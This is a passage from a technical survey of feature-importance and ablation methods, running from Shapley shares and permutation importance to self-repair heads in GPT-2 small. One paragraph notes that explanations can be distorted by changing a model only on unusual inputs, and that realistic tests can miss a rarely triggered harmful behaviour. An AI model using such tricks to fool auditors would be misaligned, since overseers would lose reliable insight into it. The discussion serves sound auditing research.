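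Pintér defends the axioms. In his version, the shares must add up to the total fit, equivalent predictors must get equal shares, and a predictor that performs better in one regression than in another must get a higher share in the first. Only the Shapley value meets all three conditions. The third condition judges performance by what the predictor adds to each subset of the other predictors, so someone who doesn't care about small submodels has no reason to accept it.

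### Adjusting the leave-one-out effect

As an alternative, Verdinelli and Wasserman propose that a measure should be zero exactly when the regression function does not depend on the predictor, should be unaffected by its correlation with the others, and should equal $\beta_j^2$ in a linear model. The ordinary leave-one-out effect fails the last two conditions, because it is $\beta_j^2$ times the variance that $X_j$ retains once the other predictors are known. Their adjusted measure divides by that variance:

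$$\frac{E\big[(\mu(X)-\mu_{-j}(X))^2\big]}{E\big[(X_j-E[X_j\mid X_{-j}])^2\big]}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the regression function with all the predictors and $\mu_{-j}$ is the one without $X_j$. In the example with coefficients of 1 and 0 and a correlation of 0.8, removing $X_1$ lowers the explained variance by 0.36. The variance of $X_1$ that $X_2$ does not explain is also 0.36, so $X_1$ scores 1. $X_2$ scores 0 because its coefficient is 0.

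The adjusted measure works well here, but like a raw coefficient, it depends on the predictor's units. Switching a predictor from metres to centimetres divides its score by 10,000. Multiplying the score by the predictor's variance would fix this, but the score would then depend on the predictor's spread. The measure gives both microphones a score of 1, so the suppressor appears as important as the microphone that records the voice. Both scores correctly describe the size of the coefficients. The measure is undefined if the predictors are identical, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Leaving the score undefined seems less misleading than the Shapley share of $\beta^2/d$, since no one can tell from the data in case 2 which predictor belongs in the equation.

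In nonlinear models, the adjustment reduces the effect of correlation but does not always remove it. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2024) had proposed a stronger correction, which calculates what the leave-one-out effect would be if $X_j$ kept its own distribution but became independent of the other predictors. This requires the regression function's values at combinations of predictor values that the data may not contain. In one simulation, another predictor was close to three times the square of $X_j$, which left large regions without data, and the stronger correction gave a score that was much too low. Verdinelli and Wasserman call correcting for correlation a "Faustian bargain" and recommend the simpler adjusted measure.

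Even the simpler measure can be inaccurate if the model fits poorly. In a linear simulation with 21 predictors, standard random forests underestimated the importance of a predictor with a coefficient of 5, and the error grew with the correlation. Fitting a linear regression first and then fitting the forest to the residuals largely removed the bias. Verdinelli and Wasserman also suggest removing a predictor together with those most correlated with it, expanding the group one predictor at a time. For example, removing both of the identical thermometers would show how much the forecast depends on temperature.

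### Disentangled Feature Importance

Wasserman later helped develop a method that, unlike the leave-one-out effect, deliberately shares credit among correlated predictors. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026, revised from 2025 work) argues that the two approaches serve different purposes. If a hospital is deciding which tests to stop paying for, a test that duplicates another adds nothing, and the leave-one-out effect correctly gives it zero. But both tests should get credit if the hospital wants to know which ones carry information about a disease.

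The method generalizes Genizi's decomposition, which is the same as the relative-weights method, from linear regression to arbitrary regression functions. It has three steps:

1. Convert the predictors $X$ into new variables $Z$ that are independent of one another. The conversion uses optimal transport, a mathematical theory of how to turn one distribution into another at the lowest total cost, where cost usually depends on distance.
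2. Measure how much of the variation in the expected outcome depends on each $Z_k$. Independence means that correlation no longer complicates this step.
3. Return the credit to the original predictors according to how much each $X_j$ changes when $Z_k$ changes.

If the predictors are standardized and normally distributed, the conversion can be written as $X=\Sigma^{1/2}Z$, where $\Sigma$ is the correlation matrix and $\Sigma^{1/2}$ is its symmetric square root. If the regression is also linear, steps 2 and 3 are the same calculations as in relative weights. The example with coefficients of 1 and 0 therefore gives the same scores of 0.8 and 0.2 in step 2 and the same final shares of 0.68 and 0.32.

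When the function is nonlinear, the scores may not add up to the explained variance. Suppose the outcome is $X_1^2$, with the same two predictors. Since $X_1=0.894Z_1+0.447Z_2$, its square contains a term in $Z_1Z_2$. The variance of $X_1^2$ is 2, of which 1.28 comes from $Z_1$ alone, 0.08 from $Z_2$ alone and 0.64 from the product. Step 2 counts the product for both variables, so the scores are 1.92 and 0.72, which add up to 2.64 instead of 2.

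The results also depend on the conversion in step 1, because many sets of independent variables can represent the same predictors. Du and colleagues call the choice of set the geometry, and their framework covers several geometries. The table shows the scores from step 2 when the outcome equals $X_1$ and the correlation is 0.8.

| Conversion | Score of first new variable | Score of second new variable |
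|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, predictors standardized | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Symmetric, $X_1$ measured in units one tenth the size | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| One at a time, $X_1$ first | 1.00 | 0 |
| One at a time, $X_2$ first | 0.36 | 0.64 |

In the last row, the first new variable is the part of $X_1$ that $X_2$ does not predict, and the second is $X_2$ itself. The two conversions that take one predictor at a time therefore give the same explained variances as the two orders of entry. The symmetric conversion needs no order. It keeps the new variables as close as possible to the old ones, but closeness depends on the predictors' units. Standardizing removes this dependence by treating one standard deviation of every predictor as an equal distance, which is the assumption King criticized.

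Du and colleagues state this dependence and define their scores relative to a fixed transport cost, a fixed distribution for $Z$ and a fixed amount of smoothing in the conversion. Their method avoids refitting the model for every subset and provides a way to calculate statistical uncertainty. But it estimates importance in a population, not in a particular network. If an auditor used the network's output as the outcome, the method would give the unused input a share of 0.32 for a network that computes $f(x)=x_1$. That share measures how much of the signal the unused input carries, so the auditor would still have to change the input to find out whether the network responds to it.

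## Removing one part without creating unfamiliar inputs

In 2001 Leo Breiman proposed a method for random forests that replaces a predictor's values with the same values in a different order. The analyst shuffles one column of the data, runs the existing model again and records how much its error rises. Shuffling breaks the predictor's link with the outcome, as intended, but it also breaks its links with the other predictors. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes both gender and pregnancy, where shuffling pregnancy makes the model predict for pregnant men.

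Two standard normal predictors with a correlation of 0.9 differ by more than 1.5 in only 0.08% of cases. Shuffling one of them raises this to 29%. The importance score then depends heavily on the model's predictions for combinations that were almost absent from its training data.

### Permutation and extrapolation

Hooker and colleagues tested the consequences on simulated data with ten predictors, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Five had a coefficient of 1, and the others had coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. The first two predictors, both with a coefficient of 1, were either independent or correlated at 0.9, and the rest were always independent. In each of 50 simulations, they drew 2,000 observations, fitted a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network with 20 hidden units, and ranked the predictors by their scores after shuffling.

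With independent predictors, all three models gave rankings that matched the coefficients. When the first two predictors were correlated, only the linear regression's ranking still matched them. The forest and the network ranked the correlated pair above the three other predictors with the same coefficient, and often above the predictor with a coefficient of 1.2. More data removed this bias when the correlation was weak. When the correlation was strong, the bias shrank but remained with 5,000 observations.

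Linear regression avoids this problem because it extends the same straight line into regions without data. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), an earlier version of the same paper, shows that a predictor's expected permutation score in linear regression is $2\beta_j^2v_j$ per observation, however correlated the predictors are. This is twice the rise in error from replacing the predictor with its mean, because a shuffled value adds its own variation.

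A forest predicts by averaging training outcomes, so its predictions are unreliable where there are few cases to average. In a simpler simulation, the outcome was $x_1$ plus noise, and $x_2$ had no effect but was correlated with $x_1$ at 0.9. For a case with a large $x_1$ and a small $x_2$, some trees averaged outcomes from cases where both were large, and others from cases where both were small. Shuffling $x_2$ created such cases, which changed the predictions and made $x_2$ look important. Neural networks failed in a different way, as the predictions of a hundred networks trained on such data varied much more in regions without data than near the data.

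Rankings can change on real data too. In a forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals, temperature seemed important after shuffling alone but quite unimportant when Hooker and colleagues refitted the forest to the shuffled data. Extrapolation may not explain the whole difference, since refitting also lets the forest use predictors correlated with temperature instead.

### Conditional permutation

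*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) proposed shuffling a predictor only among cases that have similar values for the other predictors. In the pregnancy example, the analyst would shuffle separately among women and among men.

In their motivating example, hospitals with more surgical complications have more deaths, but the association disappears among patients whose illnesses are equally severe. Ordinary shuffling tests whether complications are unrelated to both mortality and severity, so complications can score higher just because they are related to severity. Conditional shuffling tests only whether complications are related to mortality once severity is known.

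Exact matches are rare for continuous predictors, so the method uses cut-offs that the forest has already learned:

1. For each tree, measure accuracy on the cases that did not help build it.
2. Collect the cut-offs that the tree applies to the other predictors, or only to those sufficiently correlated with the predictor of interest, and divide the data into cells at those cut-offs.
3. Shuffle the predictor within each cell and measure accuracy again.
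4. Average the loss of accuracy over all trees.

Strobl and colleagues simulated twelve predictors. The first four had coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0 and pairwise correlations of 0.9. The next four had coefficients of −5, −5, −2 and 0 and were independent, and the last four had no effect. Ordinary shuffling greatly overstated the importance of the correlated predictors. Conditional shuffling gave almost equal scores to the four predictors with coefficients of 5 or −5, though it still somewhat overstated the correlated predictors with coefficients of 2 and 0. Switching to conditional shuffling made a modest difference in an analysis of 104 chemical properties of peptides, where three properties ranked 8th, 9th and 11th moved to 9th, 8th and 7th.

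The cost is that a conditional score measures only what a predictor adds beyond the others. Applied exactly to a linear equation, it equals

$$2\beta_j^2v_j(1-R_j^2),$$

which is twice the leave-one-out effect with refitting. In the simulation, each correlated predictor keeps only 13% of its variance once the other three are known. The first predictor's exact score would therefore be 6.6, compared with 50 for an independent predictor with a coefficient of −5 and 8 for one with a coefficient of −2. Exact conditioning would rank a coefficient of 5 below a coefficient of −2. The nearly equal scores in the simulation probably depended on the coarseness of the cells, which left some of the correlation in place.

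Later work fits this explanation. In *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (Nicodemus et al., 2010), conditional scores favoured strong independent predictors over equally strong correlated ones when each split considered three or eight candidate predictors. *Conditional permutation importance revisited* (Debeer and Strobl, 2020) made the degree of conditioning adjustable, so an analyst can move the score towards or away from the ordinary version. A letter about random forests, *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature*, accepts that a high ordinary score for a predictor with no effect of its own is "not outright wrong", because importance has more than one meaning.

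Hooker and colleagues recommend conditioning or refitting, and ideally both. Refitting alone can produce misleading significance tests. They added noise predictors that were correlated with the original ten but gave no further information about the outcome. When a test shuffled the noise predictors and refitted the forest, its false positive rate was often far above the intended 5%. Drawing the replacement values from the correct conditional distribution brought the rate back to about 5%. Refitting requires another model of the outcome, and conditioning requires a model of the predictor. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) also reject unrestricted shuffling in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* and propose three alternatives, including a conditional one.

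### Replacement values in ablation

Ablating a component of a network also requires a replacement value, much as integrated gradients require a baseline. Common choices are zero, the component's mean activation, and its activation on another prompt chosen at random (resampling, the counterpart of shuffling). Counterfactual ablation, a form of activation patching, uses the component's activation on an edited version of the same prompt, for example one with different names. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduced optimal ablation, which uses the constant that keeps the network's outputs closest to the originals on average.

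Two invented components show how much the choice matters. The first has an activation of 4 or 6 with equal frequency, and the output equals the activation. The second has an activation of −1 or 1 with equal frequency, and the output equals the square of the activation. The table gives the mean squared change in output.

| Replacement | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 26 | 1 |
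| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Resampled | 2 | 0 |
| Optimal constant | 1 | 0 |

For the first component, zero ablation combines the squared average output (5² = 25) with the variation around the average (1), so it mixes level importance with dispersion importance. The second component outputs 1 on every prompt, whether its activation is positive or negative. Its mean activation is 0, a value it never takes, so mean ablation creates an unfamiliar state and changes the output. That result is still useful to an auditor who wants to know whether the network depends on the component being active at all.

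Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which ablation can damage performance. It can delete information that the network uses, or it can insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. Spoofing includes values that conflict with the rest of the network's activations in ways that never occurred in training. To reduce it, they choose the constant

$$a^*=\arg\min_a E\big[L\big(M(X,a),\,M(X)\big)\big],$$

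where $M(X)$ is the original output, $M(X,a)$ is the output with the component set to $a$, and $L$ measures the difference. No replacement chosen without regard to the prompt can do less damage on average. The damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from constants, so the best constant does at least as well.

One test of optimal ablation used GPT-2-small and prompts that stop just before a name. In one prompt, Mary and John go to a store and Mary hands over an apple, and the model correctly names John as the recipient. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. By the paper's definition, all the extra damage from the other methods is spoofing. Optimal ablation's ranking of components also agreed best with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation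 of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation.

Optimal ablation needs a set of prompts, because with only one, the best constant is the component's original activation and the damage is always zero. Optimal ablation also does not prevent self-repair by later components.

Conditional replacement has a similar limitation inside a network. Earlier activations determine a component's activation, so conditioning on all of them leaves only the original value and gives every component a score of zero. Counterfactual prompts avoid this by keeping only part of the prompt fixed. But someone has to write them, and Li and Janson point out that suitable pairs of prompts may not exist for some behaviours.

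### Edits outside the observed activations

Researchers often look for sparse autoencoder features whose activity is correlated with a behaviour, then try to change the behaviour by ablating those features or by steering, which adds a fixed amount along a feature's direction. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, studied whether the discovery scores predict what these interventions do. Their target is the first-order effect

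$$\alpha(\Delta)=E\big[\Delta(H)^{\top}\nabla F(H)\big],$$

where $H$ is the network's activations, $F$ is the output and $\Delta(H)$ is the edit. It is the attribution-patching estimate averaged over prompts.

If two activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$, are equal on every observed prompt, a network that computes $h_2$ and one that computes $h_2+5(h_1-h_2)$ give identical outputs on all these prompts. Any correlation, regression coefficient or importance score calculated from the activations and outputs must also be identical. But raising only $h_1$ by 1 doesn't change the first network's output and raises the second's by 5. Replacing the 5 with any other number would change the effect to that number.

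Guo and colleagues prove the general version. The differences between observed activations span a set of directions. If the average edit has a part outside this span, we can add a term to $F$ that is zero at every observed activation but changes the edit's effect by any amount we choose. So the observations don't determine the size or sign of the effect unless we make further assumptions about $F$. Shuffling predictors causes the same problem, because it produces inputs in regions where we have no data.

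In their experiments, the median share of a steering edit's length outside the observed span was over 99.9%, partly because the samples were small. They compared prompts with the same task, answer and length in groups of at most eleven, so each span had at most ten dimensions out of hundreds or thousands. An auditor who can run the network can go beyond these observations by computing the missing gradient with a backward pass.

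### Why a probe and an intervention disagree

The comparison in the paper uses a probe, here a regression of the output on a feature's score at the final token. Multiplying its slope by the average edit gives a predicted change, $\rho$. The gap between this prediction and the first-order effect has exactly three terms:

$$\rho-\alpha=s+c-e .$$

Guo and colleagues give a small example of each term. The table adds the actual average effect of each edit. In each row, the probe reads only the first coordinate, and the listed activation values are equally common.

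| Activations | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | First-order effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1 | $x^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Two equal coordinates | $x_2$ | Add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 or 2 | $x^2/4$ | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The first row shows the Stein residual, $s$, which arises when the slope between observed points differs from the average local slope. The line from (−1, −1) to (1, 1) has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points, so $s$ is −2.

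In the second row, $x_1$ predicts the output only because it always equals $x_2$. The edit changes only $x_1$, so the probe's prediction is wrong by the omitted-variable term, $c=1$.

The third row gives $e$, the covariance between the edit and the gradient. Setting the activation to zero changes it only on prompts where it is 2, and the output is also more sensitive to the activation on those prompts. Multiplying the average edit by the average gradient leaves out this covariance, which contributes −0.5 to the first-order effect. Steering makes the same edit on every prompt, so $e$ is zero.

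The probe's prediction in the third row equals the actual effect, while the first-order effect is twice as large. A gap between $\rho$ and $\alpha$ therefore does not prove that the probe is wrong about a full ablation, and the only way to find out is to carry out the ablation.

### Results on four language models

Guo and colleagues ran such interventions on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using eleven tasks that included naming capitals, finding antonyms and adding numbers. They selected features on 7,063 prompts, mainly with a version of Disentangled Feature Importance, and tested them on another 1,755. The output they measured was the log-probability of the correct answer.

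For steering, the first-order effect was typically only 3% to 5% of the probe's slope. Sampling noise does not explain the gap, because simulations in which noise was the only source of the difference typically gave 7% to 23%. The gradient predicted the effects of small steering steps almost perfectly, but this is close to guaranteed when the steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. In a harder test, with steps equal to a feature's maximum activation, the gradient still predicted the effect more closely than the probe did for about 98% or more of the selected features. At five times that size, the gradient's error exceeded half its prediction for 65% to 74% of them.

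A second test was to ablate one feature at a time by setting it to zero. For the ablations that changed the output, the table shows how often each prediction had the same sign as the actual change.

| Model | Gradient | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

The gradient was right in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%. The probe did worse than chance because the comparison counts a prediction of zero as a disagreement. The probe reads only the final token, where many features are never active, so it predicts no change when those features are ablated at other tokens. Probes that averaged over all the prompt's tokens largely avoided this problem, but their predictions still had the opposite sign from the first-order effect in 16–54% of cases and usually overstated its size.

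The gradient predicted the sign of an effect more reliably than its size. Within tasks, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.94 with the actual effects in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama, but about 0.6 in the two Gemma models.

The probe's predictions also depended on the replacement value. With zero ablation, it predicted little or no change for 29% to 37% of selected features in GPT-2 and the Gemma models, even though the first-order effect was not negligible. With mean ablation, this share fell below 1%, because replacing an inactive feature with its mean changes the final token too.

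For example, given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Zeroing the feature that ranked first of 39 by discovery score raises this only to 0.353. Zeroing the feature that ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403, although the edit is only a quarter as large. The gradient closely predicts both changes. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing the overall results, under a rule that required the gradient-based selection to do better, so it illustrates the difference but doesn't show how often it occurs.

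In all 28 combinations of model and task in a broader comparison, sets of features selected by gradient had larger ablation effects on new prompts than sets selected by correlation. The gradient-selected sets also had larger effects than sets selected by Disentangled Feature Importance in 23 of the combinations, but the uncertainty interval for the average advantage included zero, and a larger effect is not necessarily more useful.

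### Choosing the intervention before the score

An auditor should first specify the change they want to evaluate, then choose a score that estimates its effect. To evaluate retraining a model without a data source, the auditor should use the loss after refitting. To evaluate replacing a feature with its mean, the auditor can use attribution patching with the mean as the replacement, then run the most important ablations to check the estimates. Auditors can use correlations to find features to examine, but not as a substitute for either calculation.

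This rule does not always favour realistic replacements. One counterexample is a network that outputs $x_1$, plus 10 whenever $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ by more than 1.5. The inputs are standard normal with correlation 0.9, and the scores are mean squared changes in output.

| Replacement | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 31 | 29 |
| Drawn given the other input | 0.5 | 0.2 |

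The extra 10 appears on fewer than one in a thousand ordinary inputs, so the conditional scores describe the network's usual behaviour better. But if the extra 10 stands for a dangerous action that an attacker could trigger, the shuffled scores reveal it, whereas realistic replacements almost never would.

Hooker and colleagues criticize shuffling as a way to estimate population importance, which they distinguish from a "model audit" of one fitted model. In an audit, a strange prediction for an unrealistic input, such as a pregnant man, is a fact about the model rather than an estimation error, though it may still be irrelevant to the output under investigation. Scores based on unrealistic inputs can also be manipulated. Hooker and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who distorted SHAP explanations by changing a model's behaviour only on inputs unlike the data.

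The case for realistic replacements is stronger for internal activations than for inputs, because an attacker can type an unusual prompt but usually cannot set a single activation. Setting a component to zero shows how later layers respond to a state that the network may never reach in use. That response matters to someone who plans to deploy the model without the component. Replacing the activation with one from a closely matched prompt is usually better for explaining an output the model has already produced, as in the Colosseum and Louvre example.

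## Redundant and opposing components inside a network

Two predictors with variances and coefficients of 1 and a correlation of 0.99 together explain 3.98 units of the outcome's variance. Dropping either one and refitting loses only 0.02, because the other carries nearly the same information, but dropping both loses all of it. As with the two thermometers, testing the predictors one at a time would suggest that neither matters.

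Commonality analysis, a method from the 1960s, reports the overlap as a separate quantity. With $E(S)$ again standing for explained variance, the portions for two predictors are

$$\text{unique}_1=E(\{1,2\})-E(\{2\}),\qquad \text{unique}_2=E(\{1,2\})-E(\{1\}),$$

$$\text{common}=E(\{1\})+E(\{2\})-E(\{1,2\}).$$

In the example, the unique portions are 0.02 each and the common portion is 3.94. The common portion is the amount $C$ that goes to whichever predictor enters first. LMG splits it equally, whereas commonality analysis leaves it whole, so the analyst can see that the unique portions are small because the predictors overlap, not because they are irrelevant. Commonality analysis works best with a few predictors, or with many sorted into a few groups, because it has one portion for each possible combination of predictors. Three predictors have seven portions, and ten have 1,023.

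### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The same pattern occurs in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, on the earlier task of naming who receives an object. If a prompt mentions Mary once and John twice, the second time as the giver, the model should answer "Mary". In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues identified the heads that do this. Three heads, called primary name movers, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Eight others, called backup name movers, do more of this when the primary ones are missing.

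Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name, which averages 2.57 in the intact model. Removing the three primary heads lowers this margin by only 0.28, and removing the eight backups lowers it by 0.30. Removing all eleven lowers it by 1.30, which is 1.9 times the sum of the eleven single-head effects (0.67). The calculation from commonality analysis gives a shared portion of 0.72:

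| Removed parts | Loss without the first | Loss without the second | Loss without both | Shared portion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two near-identical predictors | 0.02 | 0.02 | 3.98 | 3.94 |
| Primary heads and backup heads | 0.28 | 0.30 | 1.30 | 0.72 |
| Two microphones (voice and hum, hum only) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 |

The microphones are the earlier example of a suppressor, where the shared portion is negative. The predictor and microphone rows are in units of variance, and the head row is in logits.

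The mechanism differs too, because the backups compensate through self-repair (also called the Hydra effect) rather than refitting. Gong and colleagues tracked self-repair using each head's direct contribution, the part of its effect on the margin that doesn't pass through later components.

| Heads | Intact model | After removing the primary heads |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primary name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
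| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The backups gain 1.11 and the other heads gain 1.17, so the backups account for only about half of the recovery. The other heads opposed the correct name on balance until the primary heads were removed.

### Conditional co-ablation

A backup that does little in the intact model will get a low score from any method that ablates one component at a time. Gong and colleagues therefore ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a set of primary components, and score the growth in its effect. If $z_M$ is the vector of logits after ablating the set $M$, the score of a candidate $u$ given the primary set $S$ is

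$$\text{comp}_u(S)=\mathcal E\big(z_S-z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big)-\mathcal E\big(z_\varnothing-z_{\{u\}}\big).$$

$\mathcal E$ measures the size of a change in the logits as the variance of the change across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's token probabilities and averaged over prompts. It is zero when every logit changes by the same amount, since this doesn't alter the model's predictions. The calculation needs no correct answers and no gradients. For the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, it takes 284 runs over the prompts.

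Subtracting the effect in the intact model gives a score of zero to a head that matters equally before and after the removal, and a high score to a dormant backup.

Gong and colleagues prove that scores from the intact model can miss such a backup completely. A simplified version of their construction has an output of

$$q+(1-q)\,b,$$

where $q$ is 1 if the primary component is present and 0 if it is not, and $b$ is the activation of a backup. A third component, $n$, does not affect the output. Both $b$ and $n$ have an activation of 1 in the intact model.

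| Removed | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| $b$ only | 1 |
| $n$ only | 1 |
| Primary only | 1 |
| Primary and $b$ | 0 |
| Primary and $n$ | 1 |

When the primary component is present, $b$ and $n$ have the same activation, and their gradients and ablation effects are zero. Any score based on these three quantities must therefore be the same for both. Once the primary component is removed, $b$ is the only one of the two whose ablation changes the output.

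Gong and colleagues tested the method by checking whether it ranked the eight known backup heads above the other candidates. They report ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head scores higher than a head chosen at random from the other candidates. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Score | Where measured | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact model | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching, corrected version | Intact model | 0.665 |
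| Co-activation with the primary heads | Intact model | 0.93 |
| Size of ablation effect | After removing the primary heads | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |
| Conditional co-ablation with wrong primary sets | Both | about 0.40 |

For the last row, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the true primary heads in depth, damage to the margin and overall change in the output. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups, so the method responds to which heads are missing, not just to the amount of disruption.

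The figure of 0.665 is the best result from the standard attribution scores that Gong and colleagues tried on the intact model, but two other measurements did much better without removing anything. Co-activation, the correlation between the size of a head's output and the sizes of the primary heads' outputs, reached 0.93. Each head's attention to the correct name reached 0.96, although using it requires knowing in advance what name movers do. The proof doesn't rule out either result, because co-activation compares heads with one another and attention is not one of the proof's three quantities. The labels could also favour a method based on removal, since Wang and colleagues had found the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list of five dormant heads using only the intact model. On this list, conditional co-ablation reached 0.983 and co-activation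 reached 0.955.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the selected heads produce the repair. After removing the primary heads, they held other heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads could not respond to the removal. Holding the documented backups lowered the margin by a further 0.57. Holding the eight heads ranked highest by conditional co-ablation, only four of which were documented backups, lowered it by 0.90. Holding eight heads chosen by co-activation lowered it by 1.97, although only three of them were documented backups, so a large drop in this test does not show that the held heads are backups.

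The evidence from other settings is weaker. Across twelve combinations of prompt template and primary set in GPT-2 small, the score's rank correlation with measured repair averaged 0.12. Gong and colleagues also tested how eight other models continue repeated sequences, removing four primary heads along with ten selected by each method. The heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than random heads in all eight models, averaging 6.7 times as much across model families. But the heads chosen by corrected attribution patching, which needs only the intact model, averaged 6.9 times as much.

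The analyst must also supply the primary set of heads. Supplying only one of the three name movers still gave an ROC-AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the correct set lowered it to 0.74. For a behaviour that nobody has studied, an auditor may not know which heads to supply, and single ablations may not help, because the individual effects of the three primary heads add up to only 0.30. Direct contributions are a better starting point in this case, because those of the same heads add up to 2.52.

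### Opposition in the intact model

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much apparent self-repair comes from components that already opposed the ablated one. Such a component, which they call a counterweight, subtracts part of what an earlier component writes. When the earlier component is removed, the counterweight has less to subtract, so its contribution rises. It therefore seems to compensate for the loss, even though it works the same way as before.

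A full ablation cannot test this idea, because it shows only the state before and the state after. Ahmad and colleagues instead varied the signal gradually. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in a single fact. In each model they found one or two neurons, the core, that accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. If a core neuron has activation $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, a dose $\lambda$ sets the activation to

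$$\frac{a+a'}{2}+\lambda\,\frac{a-a'}{2}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps the two values. An ordinary ablation also applies a dose, but the experimenter doesn't choose its size. If the activations are 5 and 3, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −4, far beyond the −1 that swaps them.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution of a later unit $r$, usually a neuron. They replaced its activation with its value on the partner statement, computed with the core at the mirror-image dose, and recorded how much of the verdict's margin disappeared. They then fitted a line:

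$$\text{contribution of } r=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda .$$

As the dose falls, a unit that switches on only when the signal fails would contribute a constant amount until the dose reached some level, and then contribute more. The contribution of a unit that always responds in proportion to the signal would follow a straight line across doses. Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had slopes that differed reliably from zero. The slope was negative for 52 units, the counterweights, and positive for 16, which passed the signal on. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

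These results are evidence against a sharp switch at a common dose, but they don't establish a linear relationship. A curve through the same three fitted points had about a sixth of the straight line's weighted squared error at the new doses. The measurements are also averages over hundreds of pairs, so a unit that switched on abruptly at a different dose for each pair could still have an average that changes smoothly.

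### Telling a backup from a counterweight

A unit can have a negative slope without opposing the answer in the intact model. Suppose a main head contributes 3 logits and an experimenter reduces this to 1.5 and then to 0. Three kinds of later component could respond as follows.

| Signal from the main head | Counterweight | Switching backup | Gradual backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (intact) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
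| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The contributions of the switching backup, the gradual backup and the counterweight all rise by 1 when the head is removed, so an experiment that records only this rise can't distinguish them. Removing the head partially identifies the switching backup. The gradual backup and the counterweight have the same slope, so distinguishing them requires measuring their contributions in the intact model.

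The distinction affects how an auditor should interpret the ablation. With the counterweight, the margin falls from 2 to 0, and this loss of 2 equals what the main head added to the intact model after the counterweight's subtraction. With either backup, the margin falls from 3 to 1. The loss is again 2, but the main head was supplying the whole margin of 3, so the ablation understates its role.

GPT-2 small's documented backup heads behave like the gradual kind. Gong and colleagues scaled down the primary heads in four equal steps and measured how much the margin fell when they also ablated a backup head. The average drop grew from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The backup heads showed no sudden switch, which agrees with Ahmad and colleagues, but they already supported the correct name before the primary heads were scaled down.

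Ahmad and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, using two of the three primary name movers as the core. The intervention could affect ten later heads. Seven of them fit the linear relationship, all with negative slopes. Five of the seven were backups, and one was the third primary name mover, which supports the correct name. "Counterweight" in this sense therefore includes heads that support the correct answer more strongly when the core is weaker.

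The seventh was a head that earlier researchers had found to suppress whatever token the model is about to predict. Its slope of −0.89 was seven times the next largest and nearly three times those of the seven reachable backups combined. This opposing effect probably explains much of the gain from the 133 other heads in the earlier table.

Both kinds of response therefore occur in one small model. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured their sizes in larger ones using the same name task. They removed heads that retrieve the correct name and split the loss of margin $H$ as

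$$H=D-R-B-N.$$

$D$ is the direct contribution of the removed heads, and $R$ is the reduction in opposition from known suppressing heads. $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers. $N$ comes from the final normalization layer. This layer rescales the network's internal vector, so removing one part can enlarge or shrink the effect of the rest. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.51 came from $B$, 0.32 from $R$ and 0.14 from $N$.

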